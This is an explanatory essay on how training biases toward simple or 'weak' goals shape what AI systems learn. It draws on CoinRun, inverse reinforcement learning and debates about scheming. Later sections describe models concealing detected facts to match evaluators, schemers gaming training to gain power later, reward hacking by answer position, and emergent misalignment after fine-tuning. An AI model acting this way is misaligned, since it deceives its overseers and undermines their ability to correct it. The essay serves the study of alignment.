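Weakness is easier to measure in a generative model, which can give several different outputs for the same input. Bennett's 2026 paper on freedom, the newer name for weakness, studies Explorative Modeling, a training method that Gladstone, Ji and Du proposed the same year. At each step the model produces K candidate outputs, and training adjusts it using only the candidate closest to the example.

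With a single candidate, a model gains nothing by varying its output. Suppose twelve outputs are equally likely to be the right one. A model that always gives the same valid output matches the example one time in twelve, and so does a model that picks among all twelve at random. With eight candidates, at least one of which must match, the first model still succeeds 8% of the time. A model that picks at random among six of the outputs succeeds 38% of the time, and one that picks among all twelve succeeds 50% of the time. Bennett proves that with more than one candidate, success rises with the number of outputs the model permits, as long as the outputs are equally likely and the model uses them evenly.

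The first experiment tested whether real training follows this incentive. Bennett trained small networks with twelve possible outputs, using six values of K from 1 to 32. In half of the runs the outputs were equally common, and in the other half their frequencies depended on the input. Each combination was repeated twelve times, for a total of 144 runs. When the outputs were equally common, freedom rose from its minimum at K = 1 to its maximum at K = 16, where every network produced all twelve outputs. When their frequencies depended on the input, freedom rose with each increase in K.

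The minimum at K = 1 probably arose because the networks were averaging the valid outputs rather than repeating one of them. A network that minimises squared error should produce the average of twelve outputs when it cannot predict which one is right. That average lies about 0.96 from each valid output, and Bennett counted an output as valid only if it was within 0.64 of one of them, so the average would not have counted.

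More freedom did not always improve performance. When frequencies depended on the input, the chance that at least one of eight samples matched the target rose from 32% at K = 1 to 71% at K = 8, then fell to 65% at K = 32, even though freedom kept increasing. By then, too many of the networks' samples were unlikely outputs. All twelve outputs were acceptable in this experiment, so it could not penalise a network for permitting an output it should have excluded. The training objective also rewarded breadth, so the result shows that networks can learn to be freer, but not whether they would become freer without that reward.

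In the second experiment, Bennett used freedom as the criterion for choosing among trained models. He built artificial "worlds" in which the most common of the twelve outputs appeared about 50 times as often in training as the rarest. In the test contexts, all twelve were equally frequent. For each world, he trained 48 candidate models that differed in K, random start and length of training.

One selector chose the model that did best on validation data resembling the training set. The other considered only models within 3% of that best score and chose among them mainly by freedom, using a formula that Bennett had tuned on 24 separate worlds. In 30 new worlds, the results were:

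| Average over 30 worlds | Chosen by validation | Chosen by freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the balanced test | .317 | .389 |
| Success on data like the training set | .787 | .765 |
| Number of outputs in use | 5.8 | 8.5 |

Selection by freedom did better than selection by validation in 29 of the 30 worlds. It was slightly less accurate on familiar data, but gained more accuracy when the rare outputs became common, a change that favors keeping those outputs available. If the common outputs had become even more common instead, validation would probably have chosen better.

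Bennett states several limits on this result. The freedom selector had access to 256 test contexts, without their answers, and the validation selector did not. The experiment also used the same samples to choose the models and to score them. The amount of computation differed too. Validation always chose models trained with K = 8, while the freedom selector chose K = 16 in 29 worlds, and its models had used about 43% more candidates during training.

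Bennett later ran an unplanned check that compared only models with the same K and the same length of training, which removed some of these differences. Selection by freedom was still better on average in all 30 worlds, but by only 0.006 instead of 0.072. Most of the original gain therefore seems to have come from choosing a larger K or a different stopping point. A designer who expected rare outputs to become common could have made that choice without measuring freedom.

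### From functions to goals

These experiments give good evidence that standard classifiers favour simple functions, and that this usually helps when the target is simple too. The evidence for weakness is a moderate correlation in image classifiers and an advantage for generative models when rare outputs become common. None of the experiments measured a network's learned goal.

An agent's policy is also a function, from what is on the screen to which button to press, so simplicity bias may well affect it. Running to the end of the level means pressing right on almost every screen, while going to a coin that may be anywhere requires locating the coin first. A preference for simple policies would therefore favour running to the end, even if "coin" and "end" were equally short goal descriptions. The failure in CoinRun could then come from a simple habit of moving right, without the network representing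 any goal.

The weakness of a goal is harder to observe, because each level shows only the outcome the agent brought about, not the others it would have accepted. An agent that always runs to the end might have the goal "end", or it might have the goal "coin or end" and find the end easier to reach. An experimenter could distinguish these by blocking the way to the end, leaving the coin within reach, and seeing whether the agent goes for it.

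## Inferring goals from people who make mistakes

Blocking the way to the end reveals what an agent wants only if the agent pursues its goal competently, and people often don't. Suppose a friend plays levels of the coin game where the path forks and she can reach either the coin or the end, but not both. She always takes the coin when there is no timer and always heads for the end when there is one. Most onlookers would say she wants the coin and panics under pressure, but she may prefer the end when she is in a hurry.

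Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the study of inferring a reward function from behaviour. A reward function scores how good each action is in each situation. Ng and Russell introduced the subject in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which characterises all the reward functions that would make a given behaviour optimal. Most later methods also assume that people act optimally, or that their mistakes are random. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can learn about someone whose mistakes follow an unknown pattern.

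### Five explanations of one player

They divide a person into a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, a rule for what the person does in every situation, so the planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. To simplify the problem, they assume that the observer already knows the policy perfectly and only has to split it into the reward function and the planner.

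The table gives five ways to split the friend's policy. The last two columns show what a machine would do for her if it adopted the reward and pursued it without mistakes.

| Planner | Reward | Machine's choice, no timer | Machine's choice, timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| best action when calm, worst under a timer | getting the coin | coin | coin |
| always the best action | doing what she does | coin | end |
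| always the worst action | not doing what she does | end | coin |
| does what she does, whatever the reward | none (zero for everything) | either | either |
| worst action when calm, best under a timer | avoiding the coin | end | end |

All five pairs predict her behaviour exactly, so watching her play more levels would not distinguish between them. Yet they support every possible way of helping her.

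The same is true of any policy. Every reward function is compatible with the observed behaviour, because the planner could ignore the reward and always act that way. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that what is the case cannot establish what ought to be.

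### Why the shortest explanation may be the wrong one

A preference for simple hypotheses usually overcomes no-free-lunch results of this kind, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it fails here. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs both.

1. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy. That takes only a short extra instruction, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
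2. A few more instructions turn a program for the policy into any of the three pairs in the middle rows of the table. For example, the reward for "doing what she does" runs the policy and gives 1 to the action it produces and 0 to the others. The matching planner picks whichever action has the highest immediate reward.
3. These three degenerate pairs are therefore within a small constant of the shortest pair that fits.
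4. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged. The intended pair in the top row therefore has a counterpart of almost the same length, in the bottom row, with the opposite reward.

The argument depends on using a language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short to write. Someone could invent a language that gives the intended pair a one-symbol name, but they would first need to know which pair was intended.

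So far, this shows only that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest, and they may still be longer than the intended pair. Suppose the shortest program for the friend's policy has a million bits and a degenerate pair adds 50. If the intended pair adds 500, weighting by length favours the degenerate pair by 2^450 to 1. If the intended pair adds nothing, the weighting favours the intended pair by 2^50 to 1. The outcome depends on how many more bits it takes to describe the intended pair than to describe the behaviour alone.

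Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that separating a person's preferences from their errors takes a lot of information, for three reasons. First, biases are very detailed. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person has to give the size of every such effect. Second, judgements about what counts as a bias vary between cultures, between individuals, and even with the order of the questions, so behaviour alone doesn't seem to settle them. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to separate the two without finding one.

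Several changes to the measure of simplicity do not help. Penalising slow programs does not rule out the indifferent planner, because it runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails because each of the three degenerate pairs has one trivial part. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex would exclude these pairs, but other contrived pairs could split the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

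### Could Occam's razor be enough after all?

In 2019 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events with laws and initial conditions, which together produce the events much as a planner and a reward produce behaviour. Physics has degenerate pairs too, such as an empty void as the initial condition and a single law that lists everything that will ever happen. If such pairs make Occam's razor useless for understanding people, they should make it useless for physics as well.

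He also identified a gap in the argument. The degenerate pairs are built from a program for the policy. If the shortest such program works by running the intended planner on the intended reward, each degenerate pair contains the intended pair plus some extra code, so it is slightly longer. Kokotajlo called this possibility the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. The complexity of human biases is not evidence against this hypothesis, because the behaviour they produce may be just as complex.

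Armstrong answered that the intended pair must contain information that the degenerate pairs lack. A planner and a reward together determine how far each action falls short of the best one. For the friend, the shortfall under the intended pair is zero when she is calm and large when she is under a timer. For a real person, it would vary in a complicated pattern over almost every situation, whereas under each degenerate pair it is the same everywhere. A program for the intended pair must therefore be at least as long as the shortest program that can produce both the behaviour and this pattern of biases. That makes it longer than the programs for the degenerate pairs, unless a simple calculation can extract the biases from the behaviour.

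Kokotajlo objected that this assumes what is in dispute, since under his hypothesis the shortest program for the behaviour already includes the biases. Armstrong accepted that a simple calculation might exist, but he took the failure to find one as evidence against it. He also thought the comparison with physics was weak, because prediction only requires that the pair as a whole give correct results, while a machine that helps someone has to use the reward separately. Kokotajlo replied that physicists also need to separate the two parts, to work out what would have happened under different conditions.

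The question remains open. The proofs about degenerate pairs still hold, and the claim that the intended pair is longer is still a plausible conjecture. Even if Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, the intended pair is shorter than its reversed counterpart by only the few bits needed to reverse two signs. If that takes ten bits, the advantage is 1,024 to 1, and a slightly different language could give the same advantage to the wrong pair. Kokotajlo himself suspects that simplicity is not enough, partly because better theories of the brain may not divide it neatly into a planner and a reward. People would then have to decide which parts of the mind a machine should serve and which it should improve on.

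Asking the friend what she wanted would not show which of the five pairs is correct. She might say, "I wanted the coin, but I panicked." A policy covers everything she does, including what she says, so all five pairs predict that sentence too. An observer who believes her is assuming that she reports her wishes honestly and accurately. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They suggest that people can read each other's intentions because they share many of these assumptions, which they did not learn from observation alone.

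### The weakest reward of all

We can apply weakness to rewards by defining a reward's extension as the set of decisions it makes optimal, where a decision is an action in a particular situation. The friend has four possible decisions across the two kinds of fork. A reward for the coin makes two of them optimal, and a constant reward, which is the same for every action, makes all four optimal. If a reward fits whenever it makes the person's actions optimal, the constant reward fits any behavior, and no reward is weaker than it.

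Bennett's definition of a model rules out a constant reward on observed cases. A model must permit only the correct decisions in those cases, but a constant reward permits both paths at a fork where only one was correct.

However, the definition takes the list of correct decisions as given. If the observer fills that list with whatever the friend did, running to the end under a timer counts as correct and taking the coin counts as wrong. Only rewards that favour the end on timed levels then fit, as in the second row of the table. Filling the list this way assumes that the friend never makes mistakes. By excluding every decision that is not on the list, the observer also misreads people who are indifferent. For example, someone who always takes the left of two equally good seats would appear to object to the right one.

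The definition allows goals that permit any decision in situations the observer has not seen. Suppose the observer has watched only untimed levels, and there are ten new kinds of fork, each with two possible decisions. "Take the coin everywhere" permits ten of the twenty new decisions. "Take the coin on untimed levels like these, and do anything elsewhere" permits all twenty. By the count in Bennett's 2023 proof, the second goal is 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely to generalise, provided the vocabulary can express it. It is compatible with whatever the friend wants, but it gives a machine no guidance at the new forks.

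### Being uncommitted about behaviour instead

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applies the idea of least commitment to behaviour rather than goals. The method describes each path by its features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these. It then fits a probability distribution over paths, with the constraint that the average features must match those of the observed paths. Many distributions meet this constraint, so the method uses the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. That distribution is "no more committed to any particular path than this constraint requires."

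When actions have predictable results, the solution has the form

P(path) = e^(θ · f(path)) / Z(θ),

where f(path) lists the path's features, θ lists their weights, and Z(θ) adds up e^(θ · f) over all possible paths so that the probabilities sum to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely. Choosing the weights that match the average features also makes the observed paths as probable as the formula allows.

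Suppose another player takes the coin at eight of ten forks, and the only feature is whether a path includes the coin. Its weight θ must satisfy e^θ/(e^θ + 1) = 0.8, which gives θ = ln 4, or about 1.39. A constant reward has a weight of zero and predicts an even split, which makes the ten observed choices about seven times less probable than θ = ln 4 does. The method therefore rejects the constant reward, even though all ten choices would be optimal under it, because it treats a reward as a prediction of how often people will choose each path, not just as a list of permitted paths.

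Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described routes with 22 features and predicted the drivers' routes on 7,403 trips held back for testing. The predicted route covered at least 90% of the actual route's distance on 53.0% of trips, compared with 43.1% for a model that always chose the fastest route and 50.8% for the best rival IRL method. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a much larger version for Google Maps that learned from 110 million trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%.

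These successes depend on mistakes being roughly random, but the friend's are not. If half of her levels have a timer, she takes the coin exactly half the time, and a method with a single coin feature gives it a weight of zero, as if she did not care about coins. Adding a feature for coins on timed levels improves the predictions, but the method then infers that she dislikes those coins. Neither version accounts for the possibility that she is panicking. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that repeated errors mislead any method that assumes errors are random.

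Economists reached nearly the same formula by another route. In their models, as Rawat and Rust explain, people always choose the best action, but the observer cannot see everything that affects its value to them. Under standard assumptions about these hidden influences, the probability of an action in a given situation is

e^(Q(action)/σ) / (sum of e^(Q/σ) over all available actions),

where Q is the long-run value of an action, leaving out the current hidden influences, and σ is the size of those influences. In the IRL version, the person gets an extra reward for varied behaviour, and Rawat and Rust doubt that people have any such wish. The two interpretations make identical predictions but disagree about the player who took eight coins out of ten. The other two choices may have been random lapses, or she may have had good reasons that nobody recorded. The formula also depends only on the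 ratio Q/σ, so one set of choices cannot distinguish a strong preference with a lot of noise from a weak preference with little.

### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless. For example, doubling every reward or adding the same number to all of them leaves the best action unchanged. Observing a person in more environments can remove other ambiguities. If the person follows the maximum-entropy formula exactly, observing them in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to an added constant. But this requires the formula to describe the person's mistakes correctly, and more environments can't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs, because those fit behaviour in every environment.

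Recent work either adds assumptions to the formula or replaces it. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps it and adds priors on the reward's sparsity and rank, which are forms of simplicity. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the formula with a given limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible behaviour. The method keeps every reward function under which nobody exceeds their limit. This allows any pattern of mistakes, including panic under a timer, as long as the total shortfall is small enough.

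Suppose the values of the coin and the end add up to 1, and the player who takes the coin at 80% of forks loses at most 0.1 per fork on average. The coin can then be worth at most 0.75, because at that value she loses 0.5 with each wrong turn and makes one at 20% of forks. It must also be worth at least about 0.44, because below that, taking the coin so often would lose her more than 0.1 per fork. This range includes 0.5, where the coin and the end are equally good. No choice is a mistake under such a constant reward, so it satisfies any limit on the average loss, however strict.

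Kim and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest ways around it. One is to choose the remaining reward that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a baseline known to be worse. If the baseline is a player who is equally likely to take either path at each fork, this rule picks 0.75, the strongest preference for the game's coin that the limit allows.

Kim and colleagues prove that several poor demonstrators can together be as informative as a good one. If the demonstrators cover enough of the task and some of the limits are nearly exact, every reward that remains makes ideal behaviour close to optimal, even if no demonstrator behaved that well. In one test, demonstrators crossed a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals, and each knew how to use only one. They measured how far the ideal route fell short of optimal under the reward that each method recovered. As the number of demonstrators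 rose from one to twenty, the average shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with a maximum-entropy method.

They also trained a small language model on arithmetic problems, using five demonstrators who each knew one of five tools. The learned scores ranked a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one in 70.2% of comparisons on average, compared with 32.3% for the maximum-entropy method. The maximum-entropy method did worse than the 50% a constant reward would get because it treated the demonstrators' common errors as intended.

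Someone still has to supply the limits on error, and these are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward. When nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance, but that check requires its own standard of good behaviour.

Information about how a person reaches decisions may also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob's confident play suggests that his is even better. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want to win his money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and be relying on his confidence as a sign that she will. The action is the same in both cases, although one reward is the exact negative of the other. Seeing her decision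 procedure could help an observer distinguish the two cases, by showing whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But the observer would still need to know which activity in her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob.

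## Which bias makes a wrong goal less likely

People who train an AI system have to infer its goal from its behaviour, but they also have some influence over which goal it learns. A preference for goals with short descriptions can help by ruling out contrived goals, but it can do harm when the proxy goal has a shorter description than the intended one.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) describes how a preference for simplicity can both help and hurt systems that learn from imperfect human feedback. Scattered mistakes follow no short rule, so a model that prefers simple explanations may learn the intended behaviour and ignore the mistakes. In a 2023 experiment the paper cites, strong models trained on a weaker model's answers avoided some of its errors. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because they can follow a short rule. If raters tend to reward agreement,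 for example, "agree with the user" accounts for much of the feedback, and a preference for simplicity makes a model more likely to learn it.

### The honest answer and the expected answer

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has described a case in which the shorter rule is the worse one. A model watches several days of video and answers questions about what happens next. It is trained on answers from people who have seen the later events. The model might learn to answer honestly by translating its own picture of the world into words, or it might learn the shorter rule of predicting what the people would say. The two rules give the same answers as long as the people are right. But if someone is blackmailing Alice and has hidden it well, a model that follows the shorter rule will conceal the blackmail even if it has detected it.

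A rule that predicts what people would say may take fewer bits than one that answers honestly, because a good model of the world already includes people and the way they talk. Honest answers need a separate translation from the model's internal concepts into language. Christiano's illustrative figures are 1,000 bits for prediction and 10,000 for the translation, so weighting rules by length would favour prediction by 2^9,000 to 1. He sketched another prior under which the translation would save as many bits elsewhere as it uses, but he expected this only to make the two rules equally likely.

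Weakness does not favour honesty here either. Each rule permits only one answer to each question, so the rules are equally weak. A weaker rule would accept either answer, and a model that followed it could still conceal the blackmail.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that better labels cannot guarantee honesty. In one example, a model learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer who labels every training example correctly but would miss subtle bugs in harder code. "Say whether the code works" and "say what the engineer would say" both earn full marks in training. The theorem covers training methods that have no preference among agents whose behaviour in training is optimal. If the evaluator would make mistakes in any situation outside training, such a method may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. If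 the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every optimal agent simulates the evaluator. An inductive bias is a preference among optimal agents, which the theorem assumes is absent, so some bias might still make honesty likely when the labels are correct.

Harris and colleagues tried to separate honesty from agreement by describing the evaluator to the model. They trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to judge users' answers to one-digit addition problems. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while accepting it earned *s* points, with *s* between 0.5 and 1.5. If all values of *s* are equally likely, accepting wrong answers also earns 1 point on average, so a model that cannot see *s* gains nothing from honesty. Some models were given a label describing how easily the evaluator could be swayed.

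After training, the researchers gave these models a label that the models had never seen, for a perfectly strict evaluator. The models accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for models trained without labels. Results varied widely because the models in three of the nine training runs never learned to use the label. The models trained without labels stayed close to the original model's rate of 47.4%, so they showed no sign of a bias towards honesty that could break the tie.

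### Simple goals and scheming

A capable system might also behave well in training for its own reasons. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines training-gaming as tailoring behaviour to satisfy the training process instead of pursuing the intended objective directly. A schemer is a system that does this to gain power later. Hubinger and colleagues gave an early account of this possibility in the 2019 paper that introduced the red-doors example. They focused on learned optimisers, which are trained systems that search internally for actions that score well on their own objective.

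*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) explains how a preference for short programs could select such a system:

1. A short program can be a powerful optimiser if it combines a simple objective with a general method of search and has plenty of computing power. For a complex enough task, the shortest program that succeeds is probably of this kind.
2. Many of these optimisers would benefit from being selected, so they would perform well in training whatever their objectives were.
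3. Most objectives, and especially most very simple ones, differ from the intended one.

If all three steps hold, the shortest successful program probably has the wrong goal. The second step removes most of the evidence that training would otherwise provide about that goal. An ordinary CoinRun agent needs a goal that leads it to the coin, but a schemer would collect the coin whatever its goal. The CoinRun agents were far too limited to scheme, and Hubinger notes that the argument does not apply straightforwardly to real machine learning.

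Hubinger argues that a preference for fast programs is not enough to prevent scheming, even though a schemer spends time checking whether it is still in training. If the tasks are varied, the fastest program may be one that searches for a new solution to each task, and a fast search may find a solution that schemes. One commenter objected that a really fast program would store good solutions instead of searching.

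In the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to estimate the size of a schemer's simplicity advantage. He measures simplicity mainly by the number of parameters a network needs for an algorithm. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept takes about a million parameters, so leaving one out would save a millionth of the model's parameters. A schemer would save even less, because it has to understand what its trainers want in order to give it to them.

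It still takes some parameters to point to one concept as the goal. With 2^50 concepts to choose from, 50 bits are enough to pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, a schemer with the simplest possible goal saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

Whether a 50-bit advantage is small depends on how training turns simplicity into probability. Fifty bits is a negligible share of the model's capacity, but if each extra bit halves the prior probability, a goal that is 50 bits simpler is 2^50 (about 10^15) times as probable under the prior. In the sampling experiments on small networks, probability fell steeply with complexity, but those experiments concerned whole functions rather than goals inside a large model.

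Carlsmith also sees reasons to doubt the argument. A schemer has to reason about when to cooperate and when to stop, and that reasoning may take extra parameters. A very strong preference for simple goals would also mean that, if "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training on a game about gold coins should produce a system that tries to maximise hydrogen. Carlsmith is sceptical of this, partly because he suspects that the path training takes matters.

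Brown and Young's experiments with maze agents support that doubt. When an agent learned two goals that shared a feature, one after the other, reversing the order could significantly change what it pursued later. A fixed ranking of goals, whether by length or by weakness, does not depend on the order in which they are learned.

### Counting the goals that fit

Another argument for expecting schemers is that they could have many different goals. A system that behaves well because it shares its designers' aims needs a fairly specific goal, while almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer. According to this argument, if most of the goals that fit the training data would make a system a schemer, training will probably produce one. Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser version, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious weight.

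Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show neural networks cannot learn addition. Two numbers of up to four digits can be paired in 100 million ways, with 19,999 possible sums. After a network has trained on 992 of these problems, about 10^430,096,561 functions fit those examples, and almost all of them give wrong answers to most other problems. Yet trained networks do generalise on this task. Other researchers, however, have deliberately trained image classifiers that get nearly all their training examples right but do no better than chance on new ones.

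Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the assumption that all possibilities are equally likely. Under that assumption, the answer depends on how one divides the possibilities, and weakness has the same problem. They add that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that a system has a goal beyond its behaviour. A frog that snaps at flies also snaps at small black dots, and they think there may be no further fact about which of the two it is aiming at. If so, training only has to produce the right behaviour in the situations the system is likely to meet. This is more reassuring if deployment resembles training than if it differs, as when the coin is moved. They describe behaviour in unfamiliar situations as a major open question.

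Some critics replied that the argument should count padded programs instead of functions. Addition then has a much higher count than a function that memorises 992 answers and is wrong elsewhere, because addition has a shorter program. The counting argument and the simplicity argument become the same, and whether it favours schemers depends on how many bits each kind of system needs.

Suppose it takes 10 bits to point to the intended goal. In a schemer, those bits can take almost any values, since almost any goal will do, but a schemer needs t bits of extra machinery for reasoning about its training. The ratio of schemers to systems with the intended goal is then 2^(10−t). If t is 4, there are 64 times as many schemers, and if t is 20, there are 1,024 times as many systems with the intended goal. Nobody has measured t, but a very capable system may already have most of the machinery for other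 purposes, which would make t small.

Another reply was that people learned that networks generalise only by experiment. Before those experiments, a high probability of overfitting would have been a reasonable estimate, and the evidence about scheming may be at a similarly early stage.

### Does a bias towards simple functions answer the book?

The dispute resumed in 2025 after Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. In an online discussion of the book, a staff member at their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared training to drawing a few lines and accepting any shape that fits them. Many shapes fit, and most look nothing like the one the developers intended.

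A critic who shared the book's alarm about superintelligence objected to the comparison because it ignores how complicated each shape is. Networks favour simple functions, so the question should be whether the simplest function that fits the data is the intended one. The critic also cited evidence that training is fairly predictable, such as the finding that separately trained networks often represent their data in similar ways. The book suggests instead that an AI's preferences might differ from one training run to the next.

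The staff member replied that the bias is real but gives only modest grounds for hope. A tiger's orange coat is obvious to humans, but its prey cannot easily tell orange from green, so natural selection never removed the colour. Likewise, a trained system could be simple in every respect its tests cover and strange in others. He also argued that nobody knows which data would produce the intended shape. The critic thought this was a better argument than the one about shapes.

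The bias towards simple functions weakens the claim that training could produce almost any goal, but it does not show that training will produce the intended one. The CoinRun agents reliably learned a very simple behaviour, something close to "move right", instead of the intended one. If training is predictable, though, developers can study such failures in small systems and look for data that prevents them.

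### The safety case for weak goals

The counting argument and weakness both involve counting, but the counting argument concerns how many goals of a certain kind fit the examples, while weakness is the number of outcomes that a single goal permits. Suppose training leaves ten outcomes undecided, and that ten goals each permit exactly one of them while one goal permits all ten. If every goal is equally likely, training is ten times as likely to produce one of the narrow goals as the permissive one. If each goal instead has a weight of 2 to the power of the number of these outcomes it permits, the narrow goals have a total weight of 20 and the permissive goal has a weight of 1,024.

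A learner that favoured weakness would therefore be unlikely to end up with a goal such as maximising hydrogen, which very few outcomes satisfy. This is a point in favour of weak goals, because a system with a narrow proxy goal has a reason to prevent many outcomes that people may want, and a weaker goal excludes fewer of them. In the coin game, if the designer sends the agent to the coin and it misses the end as a result, an agent with the goal "coin or end" still succeeds, while one with the goal "end" fails. The agent with the weaker goal should be easier to redirect, although nobody seems to have tested this.

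The case against weak goals is that they also permit outcomes nobody wants, such as running past the coin. An agent with the goal "coin or end" has no reason to resist correction, but it may run past the coin until someone corrects it.

How well such an agent does depends on its rule for choosing among permitted outcomes. Suppose there are 100 levels, and the coin is always off the direct path to the end. On 60 of them the agent can reach both the coin and the end, and on the other 40 it has to choose. Running straight to the end always takes the least effort. If the designer wants the coin, the agent collects the following number of coins, on average, under three different rules:

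| Goal | Least effort | Both if possible, otherwise pick at random | Both if possible, otherwise ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| coin or end | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| coin | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| end | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| coin and end | 60 | 60 | 60 |

All three rules apply only to outcomes that the agent's goal permits. The goal "end" rules out the answer, so the agent with that goal gets no benefit from asking. The agent with the goal "coin or end" can do as well as one with the intended goal or as badly as one with the proxy.

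The rule could get all 100 coins only by adding the designer's preference for the coin over the end, which the training examples did not contain. It would also need to distinguish outcomes people have approved from those no example has ruled out, since the weakest goal permits both. Where a mistake would do serious or permanent harm, the rule should require approval first, as the earlier comparison of consequences implies.

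If the agent also learns this rule from training, the original problem returns, because "take the easiest permitted outcome" and "take the outcome the designer prefers" lead to the same behaviour on levels where the coin lies directly on the path to the end. A designer who relies on a weak goal must therefore make sure the agent has learned the right rule for using it.

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes a similar trade-off. Limiting how much training updates a system's desires can reduce specification gaming, but the system's eventual desires then depend more on the path of its development and on how it extends its concepts to new cases. A loosely shaped desire may still be very specific, unlike a weak goal, but both leave important choices open.

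### Narrow training, broad effects

Language models show a failure similar to CoinRun's. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), a model was trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every training example was accurate, but the model learned to choose by position. "Choose A" is much shorter than any rule for working out the answers, so the result fits a preference for simplicity. Weakness does not favour either rule, because each permits one answer per question. A model that accepted either the correct answer or option A could also choose A every time, so the result does not rule out a weak goal.

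In 2025 Betley and colleagues found a broader effect, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a language model (trained it further on a small set of examples) to write code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports emergent misalignment in three families of models, including some with half a billion parameters. New training sets, including one of bad medical advice, raised the share of coherent answers from 67% to 99%. Training a single rank-1 adapter, a very small addition to the network, was enough to produce the misalignment.

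A model trained on risky financial advice could learn a narrow solution, giving bad advice only about money, or a general one, behaving badly on other topics too. Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution is much easier to reach by measures of efficiency and stability, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning a model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice under different learning schedules, which set the size of each training step. No schedule produced a model that fitted the financial examples equally well and behaved meaningfully better on other topics. This test used one model and one dataset, so other methods might still find a narrower solution.

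Simplicity can explain why the general solution is preferred, since "give bad advice" is shorter than "give bad advice about money". Weakness can explain it too if we treat each rule as a list of acceptable question-answer pairs, because dropping "about money" adds pairs to the list.

But the model also has to answer questions on other topics, so the narrow rule is "give bad advice about money and good advice about everything else". If every question has as many good answers as bad ones, this rule and "always give bad advice" are equally weak, and only simplicity favours the general one. The weakest rule would be to give bad advice about money and any answer on other topics, which does not predict that those other answers will be harmful. The experiments therefore cannot distinguish the two biases unless someone decides how to count the answers.

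The general rule may also be easy to learn because the model already has a concept for it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) links the effect to internal features that represent a misaligned persona. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests this more directly and finds that four unrelated subjects shared a small set of directions in the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised it to as much as 45.4%. Removing them only from the updates to the model's weights had almost no effect.

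These results fit a preference for simplicity if we measure description length relative to the concepts a model already has. A single direction can then represent a complicated character, much as a short pointer can represent a complicated concept in Carlsmith's argument. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spread further from tasks the model had already learned well. This fits the same explanation, but the comparison covered only six artificial tasks. Neither experiment measured how many answers the learned rule permits, so they provide no evidence about weakness.

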